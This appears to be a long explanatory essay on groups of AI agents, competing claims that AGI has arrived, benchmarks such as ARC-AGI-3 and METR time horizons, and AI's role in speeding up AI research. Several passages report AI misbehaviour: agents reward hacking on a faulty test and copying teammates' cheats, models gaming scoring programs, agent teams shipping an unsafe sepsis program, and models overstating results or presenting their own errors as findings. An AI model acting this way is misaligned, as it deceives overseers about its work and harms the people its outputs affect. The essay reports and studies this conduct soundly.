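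A group of AI agents might be a fully automated company or a market in which agents buy and sell services. Human companies need layers of managers partly because one person can listen to only a few others. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, and the employees could be copies of one agent that share what they learn. Central direction might therefore work better for AI than for people.

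Human organisations benefit from having many people work at once and from their different skills. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's groups of agents often get only the first benefit, because their "specialists" are frequently one general model with different instructions. They leave open how much a group of identical agents can gain by working together rather than separately.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

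The most impressive achievement by a group of agents so far doesn't settle that question. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The agents proved that, under the standard equations of fluid flow, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time.

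OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff told some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Partway through, staff switched to a better-trained version of the model.

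About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) of output. Spread evenly over the agents, that is only about three messages an hour each. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The controversy arose because rumours about unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had prompted OpenAI's effort. OpenAI acknowledged that the two had reached a related result first.

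The agents all ran on the same model, and people chose the problem and redirected the effort, so this was not a patchwork. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Mathematics also suits large groups of agents unusually well, because when a computer can check a proof, only one attempt has to succeed, whereas a single mistake can ruin a task with ten dependent steps. A hundred independent attempts with a 5 percent chance each would produce at least one success 99.4 percent of the time, even if the agents never communicated.

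OpenAI would have to run two comparisons to find out how much the cooperation mattered, giving the same amount of computing to one agent and to 10,000 agents that cannot exchange messages. It has reported neither. The result proves that a large group can do extraordinary work, but it doesn't show whether the group had an ability its members lacked.

### How agents behave in groups

Researchers have better evidence about whether groups behave differently from their members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. One agent managed the team and split the job among eight coders, who could not message one another.

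In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was required to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 already comes to an average of $1,445. The agents had to decide whether to miss more cases or spend more money.

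Teams caught fewer sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points for the next two, and 5 or less for the other two. But on a second task, recommending news articles when the most popular ones were mostly misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. Neither a model's general ability nor how it behaved as a single agent was a good guide to how a team would behave.

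Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own parts, so teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix the harm when they found it. Across the models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, which fell to 4 points after adjusting for testing, finding harm and trying to fix it. This adjustment cannot prove what caused the gap, and it explained less of the gap on the news task.

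The attempted remedies are more convincing evidence, because the researchers changed the teams directly. On the sepsis task, the only reliable fix combined a safety specification written by the manager with giving one coder authority over the whole program's safety. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Four in five may therefore overstate how often failures can be repaired when they belong to the whole system rather than to any one part. All five models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently. But each team ran on the same model as the single agent it was compared with, which is good evidence that organisation alone can make a group less safe than its members.

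Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

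Rejecting the cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code from six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30 percent.

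Some of this has little to do with groups. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy, but Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams did so without it. A developer could also discover copying by showing a single agent a fake record of its teammates' work. Whether agents copy also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

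The spread through a network is more clearly a property of the group, because it depends on who sees whose work and whether anyone posts a warning. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

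## Tests of general ability

Two technology executives announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, referring to a single model, GPT-6 Astra, rather than a network of agents. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he was vaguer and thought the model that crosses "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

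Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". It was his second such declaration of the year (Stratechery, 2026). The definition in March was an AI that creates a company worth $1 billion, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). The September post gave no definition. It also advertised Nvidia's chips, mentioning that Astra had trained on about 100,000 of them and that 400,000 more were on the way.

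The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), found no definition, test or threshold in either man's statement. It also found that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra with the many they have proposed. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the best known: Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a typed conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain from its design. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed components of general intelligence. Some tests on the list, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, need a body, which Astra doesn't have.

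GDPval is OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, the standard in its charter. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' October 2026 report on Astra's scores. The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which a more capable internal model found.

### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had already agreed on a standard in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out their bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity.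 If not, Brundage will give $20,000. The tasks fall into three groups.

- Ordinary adults: follow a new film, including the plot twists and the jokes; understand a new novel equally well; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
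- The most capable people: write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level scientific discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Ten separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges acceptable to both men decides. Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

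We would learn much less from a failure. An AI that matched ordinary adults and experts on every task in the first two groups would have only six successes. To meet the terms of the bet, it would also need two from the third group, which hardly any human could manage. Forrester similarly complains that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. At least two now look achievable. Astra has translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, although the bet requires success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. It has also learned to play unfamiliar games very well, at least in one version of the test.

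### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to François Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to try the controls, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games and recorded how many actions the median successful player needed on each level. An AI scores well by finishing levels without using many more actions than that.

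People can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but a typical person would not score 100 percent, because many players get stuck or take more actions than the median. OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

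ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. It lets the model write notes to itself, but the rest of the model's reasoning is lost between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

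| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two well-known scores come from different effort levels. The gap between harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Effort hardly affects the score with the adapter. Higher spending by ARC Prize does not explain Astra's better results with the adapter, because those runs were cheaper than the Standard runs at every effort level. The adapter runs cost roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, and the Standard runs cost roughly $26,000 to $50,000.

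Memory seems to account for most of the difference. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so it had to work out the game afresh every time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when its record of the game grew too long. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize, which has none, found the same effect in its own runs with Astra.

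There is a good case for either harness. The Standard harness puts Astra at a disadvantage, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. But it also gives a like-for-like comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. Astra took good notes, inventing a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It still scored no higher than 62.7 percent with them.

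Giving a model different software also changes its results. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run code, and for one maze game it built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize does not compare that run with people, who had no such tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5's score rose from a listed 30.16 percent to 99.95 percent with the Strands toolkit for building agents. The report promotes a product, but the size of the increase suggests that model rankings could partly reflect the software used with each model.

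A single score therefore describes a model together with its memory, tools and settings. If a government treated 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 as a sign of AGI, Astra would pass or fail depending on a technical choice that few legislators have heard of. Keeping the harness fixed makes sense for tracking progress over several years. The best available harness is more relevant for judging what a model could do to jobs or computer security, because customers and criminals will use whatever works.

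ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI, even with the higher score. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had thought that AI might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. But with the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. Within the game, that is efficient learning in Chollet's sense, but the count leaves out everything Astra practised in training.

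### Ten faculties and their average

Testing many faculties separately avoids relying on a single kind of puzzle. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio.

The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The paper divides each into narrower abilities and adapts the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Each broad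 ability is worth 10 percent of the total, and a system needs 100 percent to count as AGI.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 9 out of 10 for general knowledge. It scored 7 for reasoning, 6 for hearing, 4 each for vision, working memory and memory retrieval, and 3 for speed. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, an ability people use to remember the plot of a film, a colleague's preferences or the steps of a procedure long after learning them. Newer models have since replaced both systems.

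The equal weighting is debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to reward breadth, but few employers would consider reaction time as important as reasoning. It is also unclear whether a theory of human abilities suits machines. The theory groups abilities by how they vary together among people, but GPT-5 combined full marks in mathematics with no lasting memory, which is very rare in a person. The method's great advantage is that it tests basic faculties that a difficult exam can miss. For example, a law exam might not reveal that a model can't remember a client from one week to the next.

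The average can hide such a gap. A system that scores 100 percent in nine domains and zero in the tenth gets 90 percent overall. Under the paper's rule that system isn't AGI, but a reader could take "90 percent" to mean it is slightly worse than a person at everything, when it lacks one faculty completely.

A weak score lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. For ten domains, the geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. With nine perfect scores and one zero, the ordinary average is 90 percent and the geometric mean is zero. If the weak domain improves to 10 percent, the ordinary average becomes 91 percent and the geometric mean 79 percent. At 50 percent, they are 95 and 93 percent. The penalty is therefore severe for a missing ability but mild for one that is only below standard.

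But GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a geometric mean of zero, although GPT-5 is plainly the better system. Publishing the average next to the lowest score would be more informative. GPT-4 would get 27 and 0, and GPT-5 would get 57 and 0, which would make it clear that one faculty was still missing after two years of rapid progress.

A missing faculty matters less if something else can replace it. Astra's two scores are encouraging because external memory made up for most of what it lacked under the Standard harness. However, a game is fairly short, and memory that lasts for months is harder to replace with a file of notes, since somebody has to decide what to write down before knowing what will matter.

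### Uneven abilities

Researchers call this kind of very uneven ability a jagged profile, and AI is strongest in mathematics. GPT-4 earned 4 out of 10 for the subject in 2023. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI. The conjecture states that if a network stays connected whenever any one link is cut, it has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for decades. Astra then helped to improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers, Axios reported. Astra also scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Together with the Navier–Stokes proof, these results put AI well beyond most professional mathematicians on some research problems.

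GPT-5.6 Sol had settled that old conjecture, but it scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3's simple games. The low score was partly due to the harness. With a harness that gave it better memory, the model reached 38.3 percent on the public games, compared with an estimated 48 percent for an average person. So it was worse than people at learning the games, but by much less than the original score implied. Two months later, Astra was better at the games than most people.

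Astra scores lower on other tests. The AGI Society lists 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves typed commands, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests are not on the same scale, so these are not necessarily Astra's weakest areas. A score of 41 percent would be a strength if human experts scored 30 percent on the same test, but a serious weakness if they scored 95. Comparisons with people doing the same work are better evidence. When the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own staff's tasks, none met Epoch's usual standard on any of them.

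AI models may be so strong at mathematics partly because answers are easy to check. A developer can give a model huge numbers of problems in training and reward only the correct answers. An obituary or a hiring decision is harder to mark. Marcus expects Astra, like other recent models, to do best where answers can be verified and to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world.

The choice of tests can make AI's abilities look more uneven than they are. Companies advertise the tests on which their models do well, while organisations such as ARC Prize look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. When models master one set, ARC Prize makes another. Critics will probably always have a known weakness to point to, even if weaknesses become rarer and matter less. A useful measure would be how long researchers have to search before they find a new one. If it took a team a week in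 2025 and takes a year in 2028, AI's abilities have become much more even, regardless of scores on the latest test.

### The argument that general intelligence is already here

Some researchers think that a jagged profile doesn't rule out general intelligence, because people have uneven abilities too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made this case in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that the best language models were already general because they could handle a wide range of topics, tasks and languages, including tasks they hadn't been specifically trained to do. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1940s computer that was slow and awkward by later standards but still general-purpose.

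Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. The four authors come from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They don't require perfection, mastery of every subject or superintelligence, because no individual person meets those requirements. They also don't require a machine to think the way people do.

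Chen and colleagues propose judging machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, by what they say and do. They divide the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first tier is ordinary conversation and literacy. In a Turing test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues think that current models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is more than we ask of a human being.

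They briefly answer several objections. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. They compare models' lack of bodies to the physicist Stephen Hawking's paralysis, which did not make him less intelligent. To the objection that models wait for instructions, they reply that the Oracle of Delphi did too, and that a source of accurate answers would be intelligent even if it never started a conversation. On the objection that models need far more examples than children do, they say that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year.

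In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between human minds and language models. Vannacci argues that we do not fully understand how human minds work, whereas we know that language models work by statistically predicting the next fragment of text. Since that mechanism already explains the models' behaviour, Vannacci sees no need to suppose that they are intelligent. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the mechanism could not explain.

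If having a mechanical explanation ruled out intelligence, no computer could ever count as intelligent, because everything a computer does has one. If neuroscientists explained the brain completely, we would not conclude that people had never been intelligent. Saying that a model predicts the next fragment also explains very little about how it proves a theorem, much as saying that cells exchange signals explains little about how a mathematician does. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, says that researchers still lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

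The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. In principle, a machine could behave perfectly by looking up a sensible reply to every possible conversation in a gigantic table, but nobody would call it intelligent. So behaviour alone cannot define intelligence, and it is reasonable to consider how a system produces its answers. Maudlin compares this with judging fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough, but not once you know that someone has been making convincing fakes.

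Maudlin is right that behaviour doesn't settle the matter by definition, but it can still be good evidence. Such a lookup table would be larger than the visible universe, as Maudlin accepts, so real models must be using a more compact method, which researchers can investigate. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the blog Leiter Reports, one contributor pointed to studies in which models pick up new patterns from the text they are given, which is hard to explain as blending old examples. The question hardly matters for the feared disruptions, because an AI system could replace an accountant whether or not it has a mind.

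Other replies concern the definition. Daniel Story, also writing at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues begin with the tasks humans can do, but call this standard biased towards humans when critics mention tasks that involve a body. The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question itself, on the grounds that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities" rather than one thing. The answer would then be yes for some abilities and no for others, much as in the table of results for Astra. Will Conner, another commenter, thought that general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that the comparison with Delphi did not justify ruling this out so quickly. An oracle would not count as AGI under OpenAI's charter either, since the charter requires systems to be "highly autonomous".

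Memory is the hardest problem for the claim that models can do "almost all" human cognitive tasks. The evidence in the first two tiers consists mostly of conversations, exams and problems that a person can finish in one sitting. Learning a job over six months is also a cognitive task, and GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage a few months before the *Nature* article appeared. The chess master example doesn't answer this objection, because it is about how slowly someone learns, and both masters remember what they have learned.

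Chen and colleagues could fairly reply that people with severe amnesia are still generally intelligent. David Duffy made much the same point at Daily Nous, comparing models with patients who have Korsakoff's syndrome, which leaves people unable to form new memories reliably. If general intelligence means the abilities such patients keep, AI may well have had it for some time. But someone with the syndrome would find it very hard to hold down most jobs, even if they did well in exams.

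## Trials of real work and AI research

Unlike an exam, a job can go on for months, and whoever does it has to keep track of the work and notice when it goes wrong. A model could therefore do well on every test in the previous section and still need constant supervision. It could also help its makers build a successor that needs less supervision. If that feedback became strong enough, AI might improve so fast that nobody could dispute that AGI had arrived.

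### Time horizons

METR's time horizons measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each one takes a human expert. A model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Task length refers to the expert's time, and the model may take more or less.

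METR puts the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR first reported about 14.5 hours, then corrected a statistical mistake. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 129 days. Extrapolating that rate gives roughly 60 hours by December 2026. In October METR still listed several newer models without a horizon, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In a November update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

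Horizons are much shorter at an 80 percent success rate. METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours for 50 percent success and 27 minutes for 80 percent, about an eleventh as long. Metavert notes that this ratio has stayed roughly constant as models have improved. If Opus 4.6 has the same ratio as Opus 4.5, its 80 percent horizon is a little over an hour.

The gap is so large because length is only one of the things that make a task hard. A model may finish a ten-hour task of a familiar kind and fail a ten-minute one that needs an ability it lacks, so its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.5, halving the length of a task improved the odds of success by a factor of only about 1.5. If only length mattered, a model would succeed at almost everything up to a certain length and fail at almost everything beyond it, and the two horizons would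 nearly coincide.

Which horizon matters to an employer depends on how long it takes to check the model's work. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours and the model succeeds half the time. If a person can check the result in one hour, trying the model first takes six hours on average, one for checking and five for redoing the failures. If checking takes six hours, the average is 11, and doing the task without the model would be quicker.

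METR's tasks leave out a lot of ordinary work. Most have clear goals and results that a computer can score, whereas an office worker may have to find out what a client really wants or judge whether a report is good. The scores on long tasks are also somewhat inflated, because models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the job. When METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16 percent of them illegitimate.

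### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The trial began when Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand over his own job. AI failed all of his tasks, though he expected it to manage them by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch then expanded the experiment to five categories of work and six models.

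Epoch grades each piece of work by hand against a list of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100 percent means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65 percent. They may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so their scores don't mean they were two-thirds of the way to replacing anyone. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

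A careful employee would probably have caught some of the mistakes. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but crammed so much into a chart that it was hard to read. Models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work.

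Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of combined benchmark scores. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it risky to let them check themselves.

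The absence of passes makes AI look less capable than it is, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. Staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models master, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. Epoch is also one small organisation whose work involves an unusual amount of judgement. Even so, these results are better evidence about independent work than a benchmark score, because the graders applied a standard that they already used for people.

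### Trials of AI research

AI companies care especially about whether models can do AI research. In October 2026, Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

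Kirgis and colleagues had reached a similar result in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both pieces of work.

The research trials covered only two questions and one training method, and a few thousand dollars is very little compared with what a laboratory spends on research. OpenAI's agents made a major mathematical discovery when they had a budget in the millions and a computer could check the proof. But these trials and Epoch's office tasks both suggest that AI is weak at judging whether an idea or a result is any good. More computing power may not fix that when there is no automatic check.

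### METR's investigation of Anthropic

These failures make it surprising that Anthropic appears to have doubled its rate of progress, largely with AI's help. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

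The case METR was able to publish centres on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's benchmark index. METR compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Method | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
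| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as writing that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would alone have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project used that figure when it shortened its forecasts in November.

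The 80 percent figure is the hardest part to check. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of the acceleration. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might disagree about it.

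METR has some incentive to be gentle with Anthropic because it needs access for future work. One member of the team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic before or during the process, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. None of this suggests that METR invented the acceleration, but the public has only a wide range of benchmark estimates and must rely on METR's account of the cause.

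The benchmarks also measure progress on well-specified tasks, where AI is already strongest. An index based on them could start growing twice as fast even if models improved no faster than before at research judgement or graphic design.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explains the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

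Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times a reasonable estimate, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

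Finding better methods takes both researchers and chips for experiments. In a simple model where labour L and experimental computing C matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(L × C). If C stays on its previous trend, making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast, which is Cotra's range, requires researchers to be 4 to 9 times as productive. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which leads Cotra to a very uncertain figure of about 10 times.

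In the same model, a useful tool may speed up AI progress only slightly. If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, discoveries come about 1.4 times as fast. But half of progress comes from computing, which continues at its old rate, so overall progress speeds up by only about 20 percent.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's staff have become much more productive, but the gain is hard to quantify. Anthropic (2026) reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that an eightfold increase still implies that researchers' output more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with that analysis.

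Staff report a gain of about 12-fold, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But METR (2026) has found such reports unreliable. In May 2026 it reviewed an earlier survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR criticised the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Surveys with these flaws are weak evidence of either a small or a large effect from AI.

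### Why developer trials became hard to run

A controlled trial gives better evidence than a survey. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who listed the tasks they planned to do. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it announced that the results were unreliable, largely because developers no longer wanted to work without AI (METR, 2026). Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they withheld certain tasks in case they were told to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

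A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks where AI saves the most time. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine hours with AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37 percent. If the developer keeps the two longest tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10 percent.

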